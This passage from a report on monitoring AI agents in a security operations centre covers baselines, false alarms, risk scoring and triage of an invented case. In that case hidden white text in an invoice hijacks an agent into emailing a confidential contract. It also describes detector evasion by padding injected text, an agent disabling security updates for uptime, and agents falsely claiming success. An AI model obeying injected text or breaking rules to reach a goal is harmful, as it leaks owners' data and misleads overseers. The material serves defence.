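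Judging by the published figures, TraceAegis also flagged about 3 to 8 per cent of the normal test runs when it used DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-OSS-120B. At that rate, the invoice agent, which runs once a day, would trigger a false alert every 13 to 30 working days, and a company with 1,000 runs a day would get 30 to 80 false alerts daily. In the exercise at the technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the agent's path, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it.

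Both benchmark agents follow fixed workflows, which suits a method that looks for fixed structure. The experiment also doesn't show whether TraceAegis would beat a simple sequence model, because the researchers compared it only with language models. They criticise two other trace-based systems from 2025, SentinelAgent and AgentArmor, for relying on predefined policies, but they didn't test TraceAegis against either.

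### Language models as detectors

A SOC can also describe some activity to a language model and ask whether it looks suspicious. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared three language models with two established detectors: Wazuh, which applies hand-written rules to security logs, and OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, which looks for statistical changes in measurements such as failed logins per interval.

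The researchers set up a test computer, attacked it from another machine and also logged in normally. They condensed hundreds of log entries into 75 scenarios and labelled 51 anomalous and 24 normal. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

| Detector | Anomalies caught (of 51) | Borderline anomalies caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 24 normal scenarios) |
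|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Llama caught nearly three times as many anomalies as Wazuh, with one more false alarm. But Wazuh and OpenSearch processed log data, while the language models read descriptions written by the researchers, along with seven hints about suspicious behaviour, such as perfectly timed retries. Someone who writes that several failed logins preceded a success has already done much of the detection. In a SOC, another program would first have to find those entries among millions and group them.

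Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove the models' reasoning alone caused the improvement, since they didn't repeat it without the hints. They also used Wazuh's predefined rules, though an engineer could add one for failed logins followed by a success.

The false-alarm figures come from too few scenarios to be reliable. Two errors in 24 normal scenarios are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 26 per cent. Two thirds of the scenarios were anomalous, whereas almost everything a real SOC monitors is harmless.

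GPT-OSS did badly because only 22 of its 75 answers followed the required format, although 21 of those 22 were correct. Two repeats with the same settings each produced 29 usable answers. A SOC that counted unusable answers as "normal" would miss attacks, so it needs a fallback, such as a retry or another detector.

Speed is also a constraint. Llama took an average of 1.86 seconds per scenario, so it could assess about 46,000 a day if it handled them one at a time. Henshaw and Karmakar recommend adding language models to existing detectors rather than replacing those detectors. But if the SOC sends the model only what an existing detector has flagged, the model can't catch what that detector missed.

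Agent traces can also carry attacks on the detector, which this experiment didn't cover. If hidden text in an invoice hijacked the agent, the trace contains that text, and the language model used as the detector will read it too. An attacker could include a line meant to persuade the detector that the run is harmless.

### Comparing the task with the actions

A task-to-action check compares one tool call and its arguments with the instruction from the person who delegated the task. It needs no history of normal behaviour. A language model or a set of rules decides whether the call serves the task and returns a yes or no, preferably with a reason. The software that runs the agent can do this before it carries out the call, so the check can prevent harm as well as detect it. Liu and colleagues cite one such system, Task Shield, designed to counter prompt injection.

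Chen told the invoice agent to process the day's invoices, which clearly covers reading 63 of them. Opening a contract is plausible if a price is in dispute. Sending the contract to a firm that is not on the supplier list is much harder to justify, so the check would flag the email, which scored only 2 bits as a step in a sequence. The checker doesn't need the invoices for this, and leaving them out of its input makes it harder for text hidden in them to influence the result, although an attacker could still get some text into the arguments of the call.

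The check is less useful when the instruction is vague. "Deal with my inbox", for example, could justify almost any email. The checker also needs local knowledge. A language model can't know from general training which division of a particular company handles supplier audits, which may be why GPT-OSS-120B caught so few of the misdirected procurement requests by itself. The company could give the checker its procedures, or have it learn them from past runs as TraceAegis does.

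Checking the agent's actions against its task would also have failed with the patch agent, because the malicious insider had made deleting the firewall logs part of the task. To catch this, the check would have to compare the instruction with the insider's authority, which it could look up only if the system had recorded who gave the instruction.

### Whether agents are easier to baseline than people

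Rittinghouse and Huang argue that agents are more predictable than people because their logic is more constrained, and that a baseline for each agent therefore produces substantially fewer false alarms than user baselines alone. The notes on their talk give no false-alarm rate for either kind of baseline, so the claim rests on the speakers' experience at Salesforce.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors point out that an agent may act differently on two prompts that look identical. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, adds that an agent can adapt its later actions to earlier results. Sharad writes that a SOC risks many false positives if it judges agents by human standards, and risks missing anomalies if it treats them as ordinary automation. Sharad nevertheless concludes that existing behavioural analytics will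 work for agents once the SOC can see what they do. The article promotes training sessions by Splunk, which sells such analytics.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the SOC measures. The clinic agent may call two departments in either order, but it should always use the same small set of tools and read the same kinds of data. For an agent with a narrow job, the SOC can build the baseline on what the job fixes, such as which records the agent opens and whom it contacts. A general office or coding assistant does whatever its users ask, so its baseline includes all the variety in their requests as well as the model's randomness. Salesforce's claim is plausible for narrow agents, but it shouldn't be extended to general assistants without evidence.

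Before relying on a baseline, a SOC can measure how predictable an agent is by giving it the same set of tasks twenty times and calculating the average surprise per step. An agent that nearly always takes the same next step will average close to 0 bits, while one that chooses evenly among eight tools will average 3 bits. A SOC can't run this kind of repeated test on employees.

### New agents, updates and contaminated baselines

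A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against. Rittinghouse and Huang expect noisy results for about the first 14 days and advise SOCs to plan for them, so that poor alerts don't destroy analysts' trust in the system. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best length for this period.

For an agent that runs once each working day, 14 days provide only ten daily totals. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter, so the SOC might estimate the invoice agent's standard deviation as 6 or 10 instead of 8. The same 64 documents would then score 4 or 2.4. The ten days also probably wouldn't include a quarter-end.

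In the meantime, the SOC can rely on behaviour rules, task-to-action checks and a peer group's baseline. It can also build a history before launch by giving the agent realistic test tasks, which is how Liu and colleagues produced their normal runs. Test tasks cover only the situations their writers thought of, so the baseline will still need correcting after launch. Ignoring all alerts during the first two weeks would be risky, because that is when mistakes in the agent's permissions are most likely to appear.

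Suppose an update to the invoice agent's model leads the agent to read delivery notes as well as invoices, so that its daily total rises from 40 to 60. Every ordinary day now scores 2.5 against the old baseline. Adding a new tool would disrupt TraceAegis more abruptly, because any unit that contains the tool is unfamiliar and therefore counts as abnormal.

If the trace records the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the SOC can start a new baseline whenever one of them changes. It can also run saved tasks on the old and new versions before the update goes live and compare the results. Neither step works if a supplier changes a hosted model without changing its name. The SOC might then learn of the change only when the scores for many agents shift at once.

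Because an organisation's work changes gradually, many systems recalculate their baselines every day. But Henshaw and Karmakar warn that detectors can lose sensitivity when misuse persists, because it becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the invoice agent's baseline covers the last 20 days, and a hijacker makes the agent read 64 documents every day. The first day scores 3. On the second day, the baseline includes the first, so the same total scores only 2.4. After five such days it scores 1.4. If the alert threshold is 3, only the first day triggers an alert.

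The SOC can slow this process by leaving days with unresolved alerts out of the baseline. Using the median instead of the mean also helps, since five bad days out of 20 barely move the median. The SOC can also keep a second, fixed baseline from a period that analysts have reviewed. A growing gap between the fixed and moving baselines is a reason to investigate, even if no single day looks unusual.

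Misuse that began before the records did is harder to find. If an agent has sent contracts to a stranger since its first day, its baseline treats the misuse as normal. TraceAegis is vulnerable to this because it assumes that past runs are normal and never discards a relationship between tools once it has learned one. When it merges rules, it keeps only conditions that occur in most of the examples, which may remove a rare bad one. But a harmful sequence counts as familiar if it occurred even once in the past runs. Checking the agent's actions against its assigned task could expose the misuse, and so could comparing the agent with its peers, unless they have the same fault.

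## False alarms, and how risk and context scores reduce them

TraceAegis flagged about 3 to 8 per cent of normal runs in its published tests with its two best language models. Whether a SOC can tolerate this false-alarm rate depends on the base rate, the share of monitored sessions that are harmful. If harmful sessions are very rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

### The base-rate problem

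Suppose a large company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the harmful sessions, or 9.9 a day on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or about 10,000 false alarms a day. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real incidents, is about 0.1 per cent. At 30 minutes per alert, analysts would need about 5,000 hours a day to check them all, or more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

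Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags. The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. When b is 1 in 100,000, lowering f changes the result a lot, but raising d from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes it.

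| False-positive rate (invented case) | False alarms a day | Precision | Analyst-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5,005 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 505 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 55 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 10 |

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day that each affected ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate and a detection rate of 70 per cent, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms is what limits its usefulness. He compared this requirement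 with published test results and found that the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to meeting it.

Axelsson also worried about how people respond to false alarms. A security officer might have time to check 100 alarms a day, but if only two of those were real intrusions, Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring them all. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate, and that nobody had proved that detectors could not meet the standard.

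The result also depends on what the detector counts. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tool calls, and flags a session if it flags any call in it. If the errors are independent, it will flag about 40 per cent of harmless sessions that contain 50 calls. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a product's 1 per cent false-positive rate applies to calls, sessions or days.

### Unusual activity and harmful activity

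In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave another reason for the false alarms. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious, so its examples must cover nearly everything normal, and network traffic is too varied for that. Errors also do more harm in security than in, for example, book recommendations. Even when a detector correctly flags something unusual, an analyst still has to find out what it means. They called this the semantic gap, and advised researchers to look for narrow, well-understood kinds of attack.

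In the invoice agent's case, the analyst could not tell from even a perfect measure of rarity whether Northfield is a supplier's new billing firm or a thief.

Checking an agent's actions against its task narrows the gap, because it flags actions for their purpose instead of their rarity. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's steps, and has the model judge whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five other detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs. They then tested all six on AgentDojo, a different benchmark in which text hidden in tool results is meant to hijack an agent.

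Their main measure was the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The trained detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, which the researchers had not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.93. That score may overstate its performance, because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

The closed-world problem still affects detectors that learn from past runs. One of the trained detectors, a neural network that reads the order of tool calls, wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of harmless AgentDrift runs. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names, so that every tool looked new, it flagged 74 per cent. When they also randomly hid some tool names during training, the rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent however many names they hid in the test.

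Sommer and Paxson also warned that anomaly detection systems are hard to evaluate, and they still are. A detector that only counted words scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, because the program that generated the runs had left different traces in the text of harmless and hijacked runs. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of harmless training runs and under 5 per cent of hijacked ones. The same detector did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

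An attacker may be able to exploit such accidental clues. Several of the trained detectors relied on the length of tool results, which the attacker can change through the hidden text they plant. Adding 1,200 characters to that text reduced the share of hijacked runs one detector caught from 77 per cent to 3 per cent, although the researchers did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

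### Benchmark results at lower base rates

In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Such high shares make precision look far better than it would be in a SOC.

AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its language model, flagged 88.3 per cent of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8 per cent of harmless ones. About 99 per cent of its alerts on this test set would be correct, because the set contained 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that the share of correct alerts would be 32 per cent if 2 per cent of runs were hijacked. At the base rate of 1 in 100,000 from the example above, the share would be 0.02 per cent, or one real incident in about 4,300 alerts.

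The same calculation works for other detectors. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agents, reports that a language-model judge caught 95.4 per cent of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the others. TraceAegis, using DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, caught 96.3 per cent of abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 3.3 per cent of normal ones.

| Detector | Harmful share of test set | Precision on test set | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.001% |
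|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, tested by Abbasi and colleagues | 85% | 99% | 32% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| TraceAegis, tested by Liu and colleagues | 50% | 97% | 37% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 8.1% | 60% | 26% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

It isn't clear which column is closest to reality. *StepShield* calls its 8.1 per cent realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour by agents, assumes 8 per cent, based on the share of user requests that are malicious. It concedes that this is only a proxy for how models behave. Even at 8 per cent, no model it tested combined a precision of at least 70 per cent with a miss rate of 25 per cent or less. For a company's own agents, 8 per cent seems far too high. It would mean 80,000 harmful sessions a day in the earlier example, and the company would presumably have switched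 the agents off. A public chatbot that strangers constantly attack could have a much higher base rate than an invoice agent.

Precision also depends on which harmless runs the test includes. AgentDrift contains some that are designed to be hard to distinguish from attacks. One of the trained detectors flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs and 39 per cent of these difficult ones. If 2 per cent of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 12 per cent with only ordinary harmless runs and 4 per cent with only difficult ones.

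Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a detector meets Axelsson's standard. If a detector raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 392 harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.8 per cent. A tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.001 per cent. A large company may have that many in its own logs, and can run a new detector over them before letting it raise alerts.

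Such low rates are possible. The Salesforce system raised fewer than 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts a day, so it must have flagged less than 0.002 per cent of the harmless ones. It may also have missed attacks.

### Combining signals into a probability

Even if no single detector is accurate enough, a SOC can usually combine several weaker signals. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to appear in a harmful session than in a harmless one. The detector in the opening example flags 99 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so its ratio is 99. For AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, the ratio is 88.3 ÷ 3.8, or about 23.

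It is easiest to combine signals using odds, the probability that a session is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. Under Bayes' rule, if the signals are independent within each group of sessions, harmful and harmless:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The prior odds come from the base rate, and updating them with the signals gives the posterior odds. The invoice agent produced three signals on the day it contacted Northfield. Suppose they have these ratios.

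| Signal (invented ratios) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.001% |
| Read 64 documents instead of about 40 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Opened a contract after reading an invoice | 50 | 1% |
| Emailed a domain it had never contacted | 100 | 50% |

None of these signals would justify an alert by itself, but together they multiply the odds of harm by 100,000, which raises its probability to about 50%.

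The lack of a signal is also evidence. Suppose the SOC also runs AlignmentCheck on the session and it flags nothing. On AgentDojo, it did not flag 11.7 per cent of hijacked runs and 96.2 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.12. If this result were independent of the others and the rates held for the company's own agents, it would lower the probability from 50 to 11 per cent. A system that only adds points when a detector fires would not include this evidence in its score.

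The ratios are hard to measure because the SOC has records of very few harmful sessions. It can estimate how often a signal appears in harmless sessions from its ordinary logs, since nearly all sessions are harmless. To estimate how often the signal appears in harmful ones, it can hire testers to attack its agents, but real attackers may behave differently. The logs still set an upper limit on each ratio. If a signal appears in 4 per cent of harmless sessions, its ratio can't exceed 25, because the signal can't appear in more than 100 per cent of harmful ones.

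### Repeated and old signals

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer if two signals reflect the same thing. For example, a busy quarter-end could make the invoice agent read more documents and open more contracts, because more invoices lead to more disputed prices. These invented figures show what happens if the agent opens contracts only on busy days.

| Signal (invented data) | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
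|---|---|---|---|
| High document count | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Contract opened | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Both, if independent | 40% | 0.04% | 1,000 |
| Both, if contracts are opened only on busy days | 50% | 1% | 50 |

In the last row, the high document count adds no information beyond what the SOC already had from the contract, so treating it as separate evidence is double counting. The correct total for the invoice agent is 50 × 100 = 5,000, which gives a probability of about 5 per cent instead of 50.

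The best remedy is to measure how often signals occur together, but that needs a lot of data. A rougher method is to group signals that are likely to have the same cause and count only the strongest in each group. This may understate the risk when the signals are partly independent.

The SOC must also decide how long to keep adding signals together. In Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* (2026), a paper promoting the company's detection product, several detections become one case if they occur within a set time window and together exceed a risk threshold. A short window will separate the stages of a slow attack. A one-hour window, for example, would not connect a poisoned note that an agent saved on Monday with the email the note caused on Tuesday. A long window gives harmless oddities more time to add up and exceed the threshold.

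Decay is a compromise, in which each signal counts for less as it ages:

current points = original points × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose an agent triggers one harmless 10-point signal a week and the SOC raises an alert at 30 points. If the SOC adds up everything from the last 30 days without decay, the agent will regularly reach 40 points. With a half-life of one week, its score never goes above 20. Three different 10-point signals within an hour would still raise an alert. An attacker who waits two weeks between actions would not raise one, so the SOC needs other rules for slow attacks.

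*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to the extremes of acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting for further evidence can make an alert more reliable, but agents act so quickly that there is little time to wait. The invoice agent, for example, emailed Northfield two minutes after it opened the contract.

An agent's signals also have to count towards the same score. Exabeam points out that one agent may use an API key for a code repository, a service account for a database and another account for email, and that a detection engine will treat these as three separate entities. If each one collects 15 points, none will reach a threshold of 30, although the agent has 45 in total. The run number in a good trace would solve this. Agents that exist for only a few hours never build up enough history for Exabeam's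 baseline rules, which typically need about 14 days, so those rules add nothing to their scores.

### Adding context

A risk score combines how likely activity is to be harmful with how much damage it could do. An analyst needs to know about the agent and its surroundings to judge either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly. The same information can help a SOC decide which alerts to investigate.

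| Context | Question for the invoice agent | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved change | Did someone recently add Northfield to the supplier list? | Probability |
| Exposure | Does the agent read documents from outsiders? | Probability |
| Permissions | Can it pay invoices, or only record them? | Loss |
| Data sensitivity | Does the contract contain confidential prices? | Loss |
| Reversibility | Can the company recall the email? | Loss |
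| Autonomy | Would a person have checked the email before it went out? | Loss |

An approved change can explain an anomaly better than any statistical adjustment. Suppose a change record exists for 60 per cent of harmless first contacts with a new domain, but for only 1 per cent of harmful ones. Finding a record for Northfield would divide the odds of harm by 60, lowering the probability from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. The SOC should check the record in a system that the agent can't edit, since a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own recipient. It should also check that the person who made the change was authorised to make it, which the insider in the patch agent case was not.

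Context can also stop a SOC from dismissing familiar activity. The patch agent may delete logs every week, but those logs may be impossible to recover, so the SOC may want an analyst to see every unapproved deletion.

### Expected loss and a limited number of analysts

A simple rule is to investigate an alert if the expected loss is greater than the cost of investigating:

probability of harm × preventable loss > cost of investigating

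Suppose a leaked contract would cost the company £20,000, an analyst costs £100 an hour, and an investigation takes half an hour. The investigation costs £50, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.25 per cent. The Northfield alert is worth investigating whether that probability is 50 per cent, with an expected loss of £10,000, or 5 per cent, with an expected loss of £1,000. Double counting may not change whether an alert is worth investigating, but it can move the alert ahead of more urgent ones.

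The calculation should include only losses that an investigation can still prevent. Once the mail server has accepted the email, the company may be unable to get the contract back, but an analyst could still stop the agent from sending the next one.

The rule assumes that the company can always pay for another half-hour of an analyst's time, but a SOC has a fixed number of people on any given day. In the opening example, each of the 10,000 daily alerts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If each real incident would cause £100,000 of preventable loss, every alert has an expected loss of about £99 and is worth a £50 investigation. But ten analysts who each investigate for six hours a day can check only 120 alerts. If they choose alerts at random, they will find a real incident about once every eight days, although about ten happen every day.

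The SOC therefore has to rank its alerts, ideally by the expected loss each hour of investigation could prevent. For example, it might have three alerts left and four and a half analyst-hours to investigate them.

| Alert (invented data) | Probability | Preventable loss | Expected loss | Time needed | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may have copied the customer database | 0.5% | £2,000,000 | £10,000 | 4 hours | £2,500 |
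| Invoice agent emailed Northfield | 5% | £20,000 | £1,000 | 30 minutes | £2,000 |
| Agent booked meetings for the wrong people | 50% | £200 | £100 | 10 minutes | £600 |

All three alerts are worth the time they need, but the analysts have time for only the first two. The third is the most likely to be real, so ranking by probability alone would have put it first.

Testers can apply the same kind of limit by fixing the share of sessions that a detector may flag. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector of false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. When allowed to flag 10 per cent of runs, the detector found 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of its alerts were correct. The strongest language-model judge found only 13 per cent. A SOC would need a much lower limit, because the ten analysts above can check only about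 0.01 per cent of the company's sessions.

Ranking can also keep an alert at the top every day because of one large, uncertain loss estimate. The SOC can reserve a small part of its time to review a random sample of low-scoring alerts and check whether the ranking places real incidents too low.

### Risk-based alerting in practice

Many SIEMs offer a simpler form of this, called risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds points to a score for the user, agent or machine involved, and the system alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Splunk says its version combines several risk signals into a cumulative score for each user or entity, so that analysts can decide what to investigate first.

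Adding points can be equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if the points are logarithms:

points = 10 × log10(likelihood ratio)

The invoice agent's ratios of 20, 50 and 100 become 13, 17 and 20 points, which add up to 50. Prior odds of 1 in 100,000 contribute minus 50 points, so the total is zero, which means even odds.

In most systems, however, an engineer chooses the points by judgement. Suppose every unusual event gets 20 points and the threshold is 50. Three events, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would total 60 points and raise an alert, although the probability of harm would be only 0.008 per cent. One event with a ratio of 10,000 would get 20 points and raise no alert, although the probability would be about 9 per cent. A single noisy rule could also reach the threshold by firing three times, unless the system counts each rule only once per window.

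Adding points for context can also be confusing. An agent that permanently gets 30 points because it handles payroll data needs less evidence to trigger an alert, which may be sensible, since mistakes with payroll data are expensive. But an analyst who sees a score of 55 can't tell whether there is strong evidence of harm or weak evidence about an important agent. Showing the probability of harm and the potential loss as separate numbers avoids this.

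Splunk says that its scoring reduces alert fatigue and that customers who tried it found real insider threats, including one person who was trying to take company data. It doesn't say how many alerts those customers had before and after they used the scoring, or how many real incidents the system missed. Exabeam makes a similar case for combining weak signals and also gives no precision figures.

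Since a higher threshold would also reduce alerts, a fair test would run the old rules and the new scores side by side for a month while testers attack some of the agents. If the new scores produced a tenth as many alerts and caught the same attacks, the company would have good reason to switch.

### Trust scores and calibration

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend giving each agent a trust score and lowering it when the agent behaves anomalously. They also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. They don't explain how to calculate the score, how far an anomaly should lower it or how an agent can regain trust.

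In terms of Bayes' rule, a trust score adjusts the prior odds that an agent's next session will be harmful. Lowering the score after an anomaly makes sense if the anomaly makes future harm more likely, for example because someone has stolen the agent's key. It makes much less sense if most anomalies are false alarms. Suppose an agent runs 100 harmless sessions a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions. The agent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each day, and is almost certain to have one within a week. If every anomaly lowers its score, it will soon lose permissions it needs, while an identical agent that runs once a day may keep them for months. The score should therefore depend on the rate of anomalies per session, and should be restored when an analyst finds that an alarm was false.

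A high trust score can be misleading too. Prompt injection can hijack an agent in the middle of a session, even if it has behaved well for the past year. An attacker who controls an agent could also let it behave normally until it is given more freedom. And if a low score automatically removes permissions, someone could disable a useful agent by sending it inputs that make it behave strangely.

These scores can be dangerous if nobody has calibrated them. Calibrated scores match how often alerts turn out to be real, so about half of the alerts scored at 50 per cent are real incidents. The SOC can check this by grouping closed alerts by score and counting the real incidents in each group. If only one of 100 alerts scored at 10 per cent is real, the scores are too high, perhaps because of double counting. The SOC also needs to check some sessions that raised no alert, because otherwise it can't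 tell whether low scores are too low. With few real incidents, this may take months, and a change of model or tools may make the results out of date.

Adjusting the threshold until the number of alerts looks manageable is not a reliable substitute for this work. Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to a type of work that was missing from their training data, then set a new threshold that restored the original alert rate, without using information about which runs were harmful. One detector still wrongly flagged 22 to 31 per cent of harmless runs. The neural network that read tool sequences detected only 12 to 27 per cent of hijacked runs, compared with 68 per cent in its original setting.

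## From alert to containment

When an analyst opens the Northfield alert, the invoice agent has already sent its email and is still running. The analyst has to work out what happened, prevent a repeat and repair the damage. SOCs have a well-practised routine for malware alerts, but it depends on having a file to look up.

### Two workflows

An alert about an AI agent takes more steps to handle than one about malware. When EDR software reports a suspicious program on a laptop, the analyst compares the file's hash with lists of known malware. If the hash isn't listed, the analyst runs the file on an isolated test machine to see what it does. If the file is malicious, the analyst isolates the laptop and blocks the file on every other machine.

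| Malware alert | Agent alert |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the file | 1. Rebuild the trace |
| 2. Decide whether it is malicious | 2. Establish the task and who set it |
| 3. Isolate the machine | 3. Find where the actions left the task |
| 4. Block the file everywhere | 4. Identify the cause |
| | 5. Limit the agent |
| | 6. Undo the effects |

Serious malware cases also go on longer, because someone has to find out how the file arrived and what it did. But the first four steps can take minutes, because a file is the same on every machine, so a verdict on one laptop holds for all of them. A verdict on one email to Northfield doesn't carry over in the same way, because the purchasing department could send an identical email for good reasons.

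To rebuild the trace, the analyst joins the agent's own record to the logs of the systems it used and of any agents it passed work to. The law firm Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* notes that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors suggest consolidating the logs of individual agents into one readable log for the whole system. Without one, the analyst has to join the logs by hand during an incident.

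An agent's task includes its limits as well as its instruction. Turner reports that the NCSC's guidance of August 2026 advises organisations to document, before deploying an agent, which activities are in and out of scope and which "red lines" it must not cross. Without this record, the analyst has to guess whether, for example, an agent told to process invoices may also email contracts.

The analyst then works backwards from the alert to the last action that the task clearly explains. The agent left its task at the next action, which may come well before the event that raised the alert. Whatever the agent read just before that action is the most useful evidence.

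The order in the table suits an agent that can do no further harm. If the agent could still cause harm, the analyst should impose a temporary limit first and revise it once the cause is clear.

### Six possible causes

The same email to Northfield could have any of six causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate change of task | Someone with authority gave the agent new work | An instruction or change record from before the action | Update the baseline |
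| Agent error | The agent misread its task or data | Nobody asked for the action, and it doesn't help with the task | Correct the prompt, tool or permissions |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's input redirected it | A document, web page or saved note asks for the action | Remove the text and search for copies |
| Stolen credentials | Someone else used the agent's key | The mail server recorded the email, but the agent's trace contains no matching tool call | Replace the key |
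| Misuse by an authorised user | Someone with access to the agent told it to do harm | The harmful request is in that person's instruction | Restrict the person's access |
| Forbidden means | The agent pursued its assigned goal by breaking a rule | The action helps with the task, but a rule prohibits it and nobody asked for it | Enforce the rule with a technical control |

Some of this evidence can mislead. A missing tool call may mean the logging failed, so the analyst should also check which IP address the request came from. An instruction under Chen's name may come from someone who has stolen her password, so the analyst should phone her before accusing her.

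Agent error and forbidden means are the hardest to tell apart. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. This meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. In a real case, the agent's preceding steps help analysts distinguish the two. If the mail server blocked the contract from being sent and the agent then uploaded it to a file-sharing site, the agent worked around a control. If it sent the contract to a supplier with a similar name, it probably made a mistake.

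An agent may also break a rule because the rule has disappeared from its input. Turner reports an NCSC warning that an agent can lose important constraints when its software compresses the history of a long task. Breaking a rule lost this way is an error, and the operator can reduce the risk by repeating the rule during the task. To recognise such an error, the analyst needs the text that the model received at the step where it broke the rule, because the original prompt will still contain it.

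In these cases, it is better to record the cause, the harm and the analyst's confidence separately, and to allow "undetermined" as a cause, than to choose between "malicious" and "benign". With only those two labels, an analyst would have to call a prompt injection malicious, although the agent, its account and its user are all legitimate. A colleague who acted on that label might delete the agent but leave the document containing the injected instructions in a shared inbox for the next agent to read. The analyst might also close an agent error as benign because nobody attacked the company, even if a confidential contract had gone to the wrong firm and another would follow the next day.

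### The verdict on the invoice agent

The analyst first stops the invoice agent from emailing anyone outside the company, then opens the trace of run 4471. Chen had told the agent to process the day's invoices. She confirms by phone that she asked for nothing else, and the company has no record of anyone approving Northfield as a recipient. This rules out a legitimate change of task and makes misuse by Chen unlikely.

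The trace contains a call to the email tool with the same time and recipient as the entry in the mail server's log, so the message was sent by the agent and not by a thief using its key. The server accepted the message with the contract attached.

The agent left its task at 11:42, when it opened the contract. The last document it read before that, at 11:38, was the 63rd invoice. On screen, the invoice looks like an ordinary one-page bill, but the text that the agent's software extracted is longer because the page also contains instructions in white letters on a white background. They are addressed to whoever is processing the invoice and say to send the contract on file to billing@northfield.example for verification. That address appears nowhere else in the agent's input, so an error or an attempt to finish the task by forbidden means would not explain how the agent came to use it.

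The verdict is prompt injection through hidden text in a supplier's invoice, with the loss of one confidential contract. The author of the text is still unknown. The supplier may have written it, or a thief may have broken into the supplier's mailbox and altered the invoice. The company should phone the supplier on a number it already has, since the one on the invoice may be false.

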